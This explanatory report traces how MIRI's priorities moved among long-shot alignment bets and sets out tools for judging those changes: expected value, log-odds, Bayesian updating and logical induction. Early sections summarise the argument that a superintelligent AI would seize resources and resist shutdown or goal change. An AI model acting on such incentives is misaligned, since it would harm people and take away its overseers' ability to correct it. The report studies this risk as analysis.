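# How alignment pessimists have revised their rankings of long-shot bets

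## Who the alignment pessimists are and what they have bet on

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The problem is most serious for superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at all important mental tasks. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. Most alignment researchers work with the kind of AI those companies already make, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and try to make it safe by improving how developers train, test and monitor it. Alignment pessimists expect that, by default, this mainstream work will not succeed before someone builds superintelligence.

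Many of them have therefore put their hope in long-shot bets, which are plans that their backers think are unlikely to succeed but pursue because success would remove much of the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has been making such bets for longer than almost anyone and has changed its first choice several times.

### Why they expect mainstream methods to fail

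MIRI's staff give their reasons in *The Problem*, a public statement of the institute's position. They start with how developers make a neural network, which is to write a learning algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well on some measure. Nobody writes the network's goals by hand or can yet reliably tell what they are afterwards. Training therefore acts on the network's behaviour, but its safety in new situations depends on what produces that behaviour.

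Alignment can fail in two ways. Developers may choose a goal that is harmless in a weak system but disastrous when a very capable one carries it to extremes. Researchers call the task of choosing a good goal outer alignment. Developers may also fail to get the chosen goal into the system, which is the problem of inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but humans ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI argues that training will likewise leave an AI with a stand-in for the intended goal, and that the two will diverge as the AI grows more capable.

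The argument that a wrong goal would be lethal is older. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent system would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. By the same reasoning, it would have an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal.

The pessimists disagree with most of the field about whether AI developers can rely on trial and error to deal with faults, as engineers usually do. MIRI argues that many of the relevant problems do not show up in weaker systems, so developers would first meet them in a system capable of irreversible harm and would have to solve them on the first try. The disagreement therefore depends on how much the behaviour of today's AI reveals about much stronger AI. A researcher who thinks it reveals a lot has good reason to keep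 improving present methods. The evolutionary analogy cannot resolve this disagreement. MIRI itself grants that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is much less random than natural selection, and claims only that both tend to find simple, workable solutions first and build on those.

The pessimism also depends on timing. MIRI's staff think people could in principle build AI without these defects, but not soon. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that when the institute polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, was nine years away. One respondent said 52 years. Someone with that forecast could accept every step of the argument above and still be fairly hopeful.

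### Why a high p(doom) is the wrong test

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. A p(doom) threshold is a poor way to define a pessimist, because the figure combines a forecast about alignment with a forecast about politics. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. Someone who agreed with them entirely about alignment but had more faith in governments would give a much lower overall number.

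The figures also vary for other reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has offered 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number to give to governments, and in April 2024 said that the risk was more than 50%. Neither answer shows whether Hinton expects mainstream alignment work to fail. This report therefore defines a pessimist as someone who thinks the usual methods won't be ready in time.

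People who share that expectation disagree about what to do next, even within MIRI. When the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research, its 2024 update included a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member. Thiergart thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term, and expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation over the following one to three years.

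### The people and institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins and is its best-known writer. Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015 and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Malo Bourgon has been MIRI's chief executive since 2023. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he was previously a program management analyst and then chief operating officer there.

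The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK government body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple, a researcher widely known as "davidad", designed ARIA's programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

### The bets

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what reasoning, goals and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an AI acting in the real world is smaller than its surroundings, has no sharp boundary with them and must reason about itself. Standard theory handles none of this well. Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the purpose of the research was to clear up confusion about ideas such as "optimization", so that whoever built advanced AI could understand the problem properly. MIRI never expected the theorems to be a blueprint for a safe machine.

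In its 2017 programme, which ran until 2020 and went largely unpublished, MIRI tried to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than deep learning. Staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about possible replacements for gradient descent, the small repeated corrections by which neural networks learn. They were not trying to beat ordinary machine learning at ordinary tasks, and Soares said the new algorithms would not be classifying images anytime soon.

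An international halt is an enforced agreement among major governments to stop progress toward superintelligence. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would stop dangerous advances in AI capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications. If governments are not ready for a halt, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team compared this approach with several others, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. It judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all the others.

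Human intelligence augmentation means raising human mental ability by biological or technical means so that more capable people can work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should leave it to enhanced successors.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Soares has suggested that researchers pursue emulation or cognitive enhancement instead of building AI from scratch. Part of the appeal is that regulators would find it much easier to recognise success at copying a brain or improving a person's thinking than to tell when a new kind of AI had become safe.

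Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier checks a system's outputs against a formal safety specification, using a model of the world. Its supporters hope to get useful work out of powerful AI without first establishing that the AI has the right goals.

Some of these plans complement each other. Augmentation and emulation would take a long time, and a halt would allow that time, so a person can consider a halt most urgent and still regard smarter humans as the eventual solution. This is roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Agent foundations and the 2017 programme, by contrast, were attempts to finish the technical work before anyone built superintelligence, without a halt.

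### Stated and revealed rankings

A ranking is the order in which a person or organisation prefers such bets. One can infer it from the hopes they express (a stated ranking) or from where they put their effort and money (a revealed ranking).

In the 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. In 2018, Soares had described the institute's research goal as "difficult, but possible" and thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time. Going by these descriptions, the earlier bets were less of a long shot than the later one.

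The spending plan that MIRI (2025) published with its first fundraiser in six years indicates how the institute ranks its bets. The median projection for 2026 was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. The research budget mostly funds governance work, such as studying how to monitor AI chips and what a treaty would need to contain. The institute describes its remaining technical alignment research as "a small amount".

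The two rankings can differ. Yudkowsky and Soares rank augmentation highly in their statements, but the fundraiser describes a communications team and a governance team and mentions no augmentation project. This is weak evidence against their sincerity, because an institute staffed by writers and policy researchers may sensibly leave biology to others, and its leaders think the halt has to come first.

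### How MIRI's first choice changed

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called the "Friendly AI" problem.

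From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly worked on building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, from which the forum LessWrong grew, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and concentrated on mathematics. It also cut back on public outreach, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an outside chronology. Ten years later outreach was again one of its top priorities, now aimed at governments and the general public.

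The table gives the whole sequence. Its dates mark changes in what came first, and older work often carried on underneath.

| Years | What stood first for MIRI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up smarter-than-human AI | Not yet proposed under that name |
| About 2003 to 2006 | Alignment, then called "Friendly AI" | As above |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building a community concerned with extinction risks and better reasoning | As above |
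| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations | As above |
| 2017 to 2020 | The 2017 programme, with agent foundations alongside | As above |
| 2021 to 2022 | No settled first choice; a search for new plans | As above |
| 2023 to 2026 | An international halt, pursued through policy and communications | Dalrymple and co-authors set out the approach in 2024; ARIA funded a programme built on it and later redirected the programme |

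Halting the development of superintelligence was still MIRI's top bet in 2026. MIRI states on its home page that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary", and its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), reports six new papers from its governance team.

MIRI changed direction more than once before it turned from research to politics. It spent its early years trying to speed AI up. Its history page lists the "engineering-heavy" work of 2017 as another new direction, and attributes it to the leadership's growing concern that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. People often shorten this history to a single step, in which MIRI gave up mathematics for politics, and the institute's own summaries can leave that impression. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building such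 AI safely, followed by a pivot to raising the alarm. That summary omits the early attempt to speed AI up and doesn't distinguish the 2017 programme from the other research.

MIRI continued its agent foundations work alongside the new programme, and Soares called the two lines of work "quite contiguous" in 2018. In December 2020, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the newer one had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. The report described new theoretical work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy as the most interesting research MIRI had published that year. The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, while MIRI's leaders looked for a plan they could believe in.

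The last bet to fail before the turn to policy was MIRI's 2017 engineering programme, and MIRI kept most of the results private. Outsiders can read and judge the theorems from the agent foundations years, but they have to rely mostly on what the 2017 programme's leaders chose to say about it.

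## How to tell a change of evidence from a change of staff or money

MIRI attributes its changes of direction to changes of mind about what could work. An institute might also change direction because its leadership changed, or because donors would fund one kind of work and not another. Its leaders could still sincerely describe the change as a response to evidence. To separate these explanations, it helps to know how a reasonable person's ranking of long-shot bets would move if only the evidence changed.

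### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of a bet is its chance of working in time, multiplied by the risk it would remove if it worked. A plan with a 5% chance of removing all the risk is worth as much as a plan with a 10% chance of removing half of it. Because timing matters, slow research loses value when superintelligence is forecast to arrive sooner, even if the research is going well.

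This kind of multiplication can justify almost anything if the payoff is large enough. Yudkowsky warned against that in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, arguing that people who plan their lives around a 1-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff nearly always fail, unless they have underestimated the chance. His warning is about plans that have almost no chance of working. It doesn't apply to someone who gives $100 to a plan with a one-in-ten chance, even though the $100 is very unlikely to decide the outcome.

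Someone choosing where to work or donate needs to know the marginal value of each bet, meaning what one more person or dollar adds. Ranking bets this way can change their order. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. In the simplest version, every doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, up to some maximum difficulty y. If people have already put in z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit solves it is about 1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

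Suppose two problems could each take up to 100,000 researcher-years. The first has already absorbed 10,000 and the second only 100. By this formula, doubling the work done so far has a 30% chance of solving the first problem and a 10% chance of solving the second. But one extra researcher-year has about a 1-in-23,000 chance of solving the first and a 1-in-690 chance of solving the second, so the second field is a much better place for the next recruit.

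One reader of MIRI's 2024 update argued in this way against the turn to policy. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and concluded that more marginal effort should go to people with their own angle. Cotton-Barratt's model gives this some support, since past failure in a barely explored field is weak evidence that further work will fail. But the simple version of the model assumes that the problem has a solution within the range it covers, and a pessimist may doubt that anyone can find one before the deadline.

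Marginal value also depends on how far effort can change the outcome. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* contrasts two beliefs that give a good future the same average probability. Extra work looks less useful if the future is almost certainly doomed or almost certainly fine, and we don't know which, than if the chance of a good future is middling. Likewise, a 10% chance of a treaty would offer campaigners little if governments were already bound to either sign or refuse it.

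### Scoring actions by log-odds

In April 2022, Yudkowsky suggested another way to value work that looks hopeless. The proposal's title, which announced "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, was an April Fool's joke, but he did think humanity was very unlikely to survive. He advised people to aim at raising the log-odds of survival, a gain he called "dignity".

If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p) and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that log-odds stretch out probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can matter a lot. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival adds about one bit, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 bits.

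The proposal was partly about motivation. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, people who believe that nothing they do has a decent chance of working tend either to stop trying or to persuade themselves that some plan will work. Such a false belief spreads to other beliefs and leads to bad decisions, and Yudkowsky thought that changing the goal would do less damage. He particularly objected to people planning as if a convenient assumption were true because they think everyone will die otherwise. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real.

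Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted the bleak forecast and the aim of maximising log-odds for the sake of argument, but he found the "dignity" framing depressing and expected it to make him less effective. He proposed "playing to your outs" instead. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win.

Log-odds make it easier for people with different forecasts to compare how much they have updated. If one person's estimate of survival goes from 1% to 2% and another's goes from 80% to 89%, both have roughly doubled the odds, so they agree about how good the news was.

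When the effects of actions are known, ranking them by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability, because they all start from the same probability of survival, and whatever raises it most also raises its log-odds most. The order can change when an action's effect is uncertain. Suppose a risky project would leave the chance of survival at either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, and a safer project would leave it at 4%. The risky project gives the better overall chance, 5%. But averaging the log-odds favours the safer project, because the risky project's average corresponds to a chance of only about 3%.

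Yudkowsky answered this difficulty by saying that log-odds are a short-term guide and that absolute probability is what counts in the end. He compared using log-odds to a gambler's rule of staking only a fraction of the bankroll. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online lesson hosted at Stanford, derives that rule from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth over many bets. The comparison holds only while there are more opportunities to come. In a final, irreversible decision, a person who wants humanity to survive should take the 5%.

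Scoring each bet by its own log-odds would also be a mistake. Raising a treaty's chance from 0.01% to 0.02% adds about one bit to its log-odds, while raising a research plan's chance from 5% to 6% adds about a quarter of a bit. But if either would save everyone, the research gain is worth 100 times as much.

### How evidence alone can reverse a ranking

A hypothetical organisation has two bets, a research approach and an international halt, that would each remove the same amount of risk. The numbers are not anyone's actual estimates.

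A research group's leaders give their approach a 10% chance of being workable. If it is, they have a 60% chance of seeing progress within three years. If it isn't, they still have a 10% chance of seeing something that looks like progress. Three years pass and they see none. Out of 1,000 such approaches, 100 would be workable and 900 would not, and 40 of the workable ones and 810 of the others would have shown nothing by now. The chance that the approach is workable is now 40 in 850, or 4.7%.

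The leaders think there is a 2% chance that a halt is achievable. They expect the public to react favourably to their warnings with probability 50% if it is achievable and 15% if it isn't. The public does react favourably. In 1,000 cases with these odds, a halt would be achievable in 20, and the public would react favourably in 10 of those and in 147 of the other 980. A halt is therefore achievable in 10 of the 157 cases with a favourable reaction, so the leaders' estimate should rise to about 6.4%.

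| Bet | Before | What the leaders learn | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research approach | 10% | No visible progress in three years | 4.7% |
| International halt | 2% | The public reacts favourably | 6.4% |
| Augmentation, if it needs a halt first | 0.3% | Nothing new from biology | 1.0% |

The leaders first preferred research to the halt by five to one. They now prefer the halt, though their staff and money have not changed. Reversing the order took both pieces of news, because after the research disappointment alone they would still have preferred research, at 4.7% against 2%.

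The disappointment also doesn't show that they chose badly, because by their own figures they had an 85% chance of seeing no progress from the start. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who answered questions under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, similarly thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

The reversal depends on the estimates used. If the public had a 25% chance of reacting favourably even when a halt was out of reach, a favourable reaction would raise the probability of a halt only to 3.9%, and research would still rank higher. Research would also rank higher if a halt removed less than about three quarters as much risk as successful research. People who agree about what happened could therefore still disagree about whether it justified the switch.

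The last row of the table shows how a bet's chance of success can rise without new evidence about the bet itself. Suppose human intelligence augmentation is useful only if a halt comes first. Given a halt, it has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and the enhanced people then have a 50% chance of solving alignment. With a 2% chance of a halt at the start, the overall chance is 2% × 30% × 50%, or 0.3%. When the chance of a halt rises to 6.4%, the overall chance rises to about 1%, even though biologists have discovered nothing new. Extra work on augmentation also becomes about three times as valuable, because people are more likely to have time to use it.

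This 1% is part of the halt's 6.4%, so adding the two would count the same futures twice. For a pessimist who sees a halt mainly as a way to buy time, part of its value depends on what people manage to do with that time. Bad news about augmentation should therefore lower the value of the halt too.

### What each explanation predicts

A change in ranking could come from evidence, from people or from money. Each explanation leads one to expect a different pattern.

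| | Evidence | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | News about a bet comes first, then a change in stated hopes, then a change in hiring and spending | New leaders, arrivals or departures come first | A large gift, a new funder or the loss of an old one comes first |
| Who changes their mind | People who stay, including some who had a lot invested in the old bet, and outsiders with different employers | Few individuals; the organisation's view moves because its membership does | Mainly people whose projects depend on the funder |
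| When staff or funders change | The new ranking survives, and the old bet stays low even if someone offers to pay for it | Leavers continue the old work elsewhere, and the ranking may move again with the next turnover | Work stops when the money does and resumes if another funder appears |

The order of events is the easiest of these to check, but it often doesn't show what caused a change. MIRI put policy first in the same year that Bourgon took over, so the timing fits a change of leadership as well as a change of evidence. Tracking individuals is more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares stayed at MIRI throughout the switch, so if their own rankings changed, turnover cannot be the whole explanation.

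MIRI has still had considerable turnover. Sabien called it "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the ship whose planks were replaced one by one, and reported that different people and groups inside the institute champion different projects. An organisation like that could change its ranking while hardly anyone in it changed their mind. Habit, though, would usually make existing staff less likely to change course. A reader who welcomed MIRI's turn to policy wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge, and for optimism about solving alignment, could adapt to work that needs other skills. Such staff have reasons to keep doing research, so if they support a move away from it, they probably have a strong enough reason to override their own preferences.

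Sabien's account of the budget is some evidence against money driving MIRI's choices. In that account, MIRI usually decides whether a project is worth doing before working out how to pay for it, and can draw on a reserve and on allies who may fund a particular project if the institute falls short. If this is accurate, MIRI mostly finds money for projects it has already chosen. But allies who can decline to pay have some influence over which projects go ahead, and an employee may not know about ideas that leaders never proposed because they knew nobody would fund them.

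People and money can also be good reasons to change course. An institute that loses its best mathematicians should probably do less mathematics, even if it thinks as highly of the mathematics as ever. Thiergart's dissent from the turn to policy rested partly on what MIRI was unusually good at. Such considerations can change a bet's marginal value to one organisation without changing that organisation's estimate of the bet's overall chance of success. Comparing stated and revealed rankings can help identify these cases, because if staff or money alone drove a change, spending should shift while stated hopes stay roughly the same.

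### Why the test can mislead

Most published reasons for a change were written after the decision, when even honest authors will remember the evidence that favours what they chose. MIRI's stated ideal, in its 2024 update, is also to "ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on", which gives it an incentive to describe any change as a lesson learned. Forecasts and complaints from before the decision are better evidence. So are the views of people who argued against it, since they had no reason to make it look inevitable.

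In the worked example, nobody could adjust the probabilities afterwards. In real cases, people rarely write down beforehand how likely a good public reaction would be if a halt were impossible, and a modest change to that figure changes which bet wins. Sabien thought that MIRI's internal estimates of success were "pretty calibrated", meaning that about one in ten of the projects staff gave a 10% chance should have worked. A commenter had asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell, and what past projects implied for future ones. Sabien named the agent foundations work and the 2025 book as successes, but gave no figures that an outsider could use to check the calibration.

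A single event can also change the prospects of several bets at once. The example treated the research result and the public reaction as separate news, but the release of a much more capable AI system can both shorten the time left for research and alarm the public, as ChatGPT's release may have done before the public reaction of 2023. Counting such a release as two independent reasons for the switch would exaggerate the evidence for switching.

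Evidence that a plan is promising also attracts donors, who may give before the organisation has finished deciding. The gift then looks like the cause of the official change of strategy, though the donor and the organisation were responding to the same news. A reader can distinguish the two explanations mainly when money and evidence favour different choices, as when an organisation turns down funding for a bet it no longer believes in.

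There are also few cases to examine. MIRI has changed its top-ranked bet about half a dozen times since 2000, but Yudkowsky was involved throughout, so those changes are not independent tests of how pessimists in general respond to evidence. Pessimists outside MIRI provide further tests only to the extent that they formed their views separately, and many of them have read Yudkowsky.

### MIRI's all-in rule

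While MIRI's leaders were looking for a new plan after the 2017 programme failed, staff described how the institute decided what to support. If an idea had even a "tiny scrap of hope" and wasn't already well funded, MIRI would make sure it got money, whether the work happened at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea showed significant hope, either at first sight or after others had worked on it for a while, MIRI would go "all-in" and focus the whole organisation on it. The 2017 programme had once met this higher standard but by then met only the lower one, and no other idea met the higher standard.

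Expected value supports the part about varied small projects well. If twenty independent projects each have a 1% chance of success, there is an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. But independence is a strong assumption. If the main danger is that superintelligence arrives before any research matures, the projects will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case the chance of any success falls to 1%. Twenty mathematical projects therefore spread the risk less than a mixture of mathematics, biology and diplomacy.

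The case for putting everyone on one idea is weaker. If returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's model, where each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, an organisation does best by dividing its people in proportion to the value of a doubling on each idea. If a doubling is worth five times as much on one idea as on the other, an organisation with 24 people should put 20 on the better idea and four on the other. Putting all 24 on the better idea would be a mistake, but not a very large one.

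Concentration makes more sense if a project achieves nothing below a certain size, or if the organisation is small and others are covering the alternatives. In Sabien's experience at MIRI, projects had a real chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned them, which favours backing such a person fully. But small, clear projects worked out more often than large or vague ones, which favours spreading resources.

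Another weakness of the rule is that it sets a bar for each idea instead of comparing ideas with each other. MIRI later chose policy work as the plan it considered least unlikely to succeed, which fits a comparison better. When no plan looks good, maximizing expected value still means choosing the best one available.

An institute that follows the all-in rule can reorganise completely when an idea moves from just below the bar to just above it, or the reverse. The size of a reorganisation at MIRI is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence led to it.

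## What the research results showed, 2013 to 2020

Between 2013 and 2020, MIRI gave top priority to two technical bets in turn. The first was agent foundations research, which produced results that MIRI considered real successes. MIRI nevertheless prioritised a new programme in 2017, because it had begun to expect advanced AI sooner and its researchers had new ideas that ordinary engineers could help with. The 2017 programme lost its priority when its leaders decided that it had mostly failed.

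### Logical induction

Logical induction, a theory of how to be reasonably unsure about mathematics, gives a good idea of what agent foundations research was like.

Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the world, such as whether a hidden coin came up heads, but not uncertainty that a person could remove just by thinking. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate this problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose that this digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a logical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as likely as any statement that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

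No real reasoner can meet that standard. An AI that has to predict the behavior of computer programs, including its own, will constantly face questions it hasn't had time to work out. MIRI's researchers thought engineers could more easily make such systems reliable if they could compare them with an ideal method known to behave well.

Their solution treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a 30% probability must buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents. New theorems arrive each day from a slow but reliable source, such as mathematicians adding computer-checked proofs to a database, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders study the prices and place bets. Each trader is an efficient computer program, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some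 fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some way of labelling statements true or false that the theorems published so far don't rule out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Many useful properties follow from this condition, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. If the price of some statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without risking more than the price of a share. A logical inductor's prices must therefore converge. Similarly, if a share in a statement and a share in its negation together cost only 80 cents, a trader could buy both and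 be certain of a dollar without knowing what the statement meant. The prices must therefore become logically consistent over time.

The method also works for statements that follow no visible pattern. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, 7s will seem to appear among them at random, about one time in ten. A reasoner who kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents would lose money to a trader who kept selling, so the price must approach 10 cents long before anyone calculates those digits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in a shorter account of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process".

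Statements about the prices themselves were harder to handle. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders want to buy the share below 50 cents, because it will pay a dollar, and sell it at 50 cents or above, because it will be worthless. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. This rule let them prove that a logical inductor develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

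They also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing set of traders, limits each to a budget, and finds prices at which the combination can gain only a tiny amount. Every efficient trader eventually joins the combination, so none can exploit the prices.

### What logical induction left open

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes a lot of computing power, and most of its guarantees are about its eventual behavior.

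No program can even calculate how long "eventually" will be. If one could, then for any statement and any price below a dollar, it would give a date after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement was provable. Anyone could then find out whether a statement was provable by searching for a proof while watching for its price to be at or below one of those levels after the date given. One or the other would always happen, because the price of an unprovable statement doesn't converge to a dollar. But logicians showed long ago that no program can decide in general which statements are provable, so this program can't exist.

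The algorithm also can't be directed at a question that someone needs answered, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. And it gives no guarantee of sensible answers about what would follow if a known falsehood were true. This gap matters for an AI that makes decisions. If the AI is a fixed program, which of three actions it will take is a logical fact, yet to choose well it must consider what would happen if it took each of the others. In 1993 a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but after the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic allowed anything to follow. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a logical inductor would probably hold reasonable beliefs of this kind before a proof arrived, but they could not prove that it would.

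Logical induction doesn't address which goals an AI should have or how to give it any. Whether that counts against it depends on MIRI's aim, which was to clear up confusion. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares gave the example of infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students can now reason about correctly because later mathematicians supplied better concepts. On this view, the achievement was that MIRI could now write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody there could write down any. Soares readily agreed that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, and said it wasn't meant to be useful to them.

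### MIRI's own scores

MIRI also predicted and scored its own progress. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the predictions and scores for its main research areas on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable").

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 actual | 2016 predicted | 2016 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and how an agent should learn about a world it is part of | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
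| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a more capable successor ("Vingean reflection") | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Researchers at MIRI graded themselves, and each score reflects only the largest result in its area, but the pattern is still informative. They gave their highest scores to work on how an ideal agent should reason. Their lowest went to work on making a system safe despite its designers' mistakes and on specifying what it should value, the two areas closest to controlling a real agent. Someone who cared most about those two areas could reasonably have been disappointed by the end of 2016.

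MIRI did not draw that conclusion. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) reported that its public work on decision theory and on agents' models of the world had gone about as well as predicted, and that its work on delegating to other agents had gone much better, scoring 4 against a prediction of 1. By then Garrabrant had reorganised the research around "Embedded Agency", the problems that arise because an agent is part of its environment. Abram Demski and Garrabrant wrote an introduction to it.

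Later theoretical work continued to offer new ways to describe the problem. In Cartesian frames, Garrabrant treated the boundary between an agent and its environment as something that depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. In infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel studied agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Neither was a method for making an AI safe. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI (2018) described several recent public results as "relatively small" compared with two papers it expected to release.

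### Open Philanthropy's two verdicts

Outsiders could read this work, and in 2016 one of MIRI's main funders, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out to assess it. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, all from the agent foundations agenda. Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four results in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote further reviews. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

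Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

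MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If this was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. But any research group could make the same prediction before a bad review, and the prediction doesn't rebut the point about deep learning, which was about the research's purpose. The sample was also weighted towards newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, so it may have understated what MIRI's most experienced researchers could do.

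Open Philanthropy made a small grant despite these reservations, and a much larger one the next year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the second grant mainly to a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

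One enthusiastic expert can reasonably sway a funder who is judging a long shot. Funders should go by the average opinion if they want research that will probably be useful. But those willing to back a small chance of great value mainly need to know whether that chance is real, and one well-informed supporter is good evidence that it is. A writer who goes by Larks took a similar view in a review of 2017's AI safety research for donors. Larks called MIRI's work "a long-shot bet" on its particular picture of the strategic situation, and thought the institute basically irreplaceable if that picture was right.

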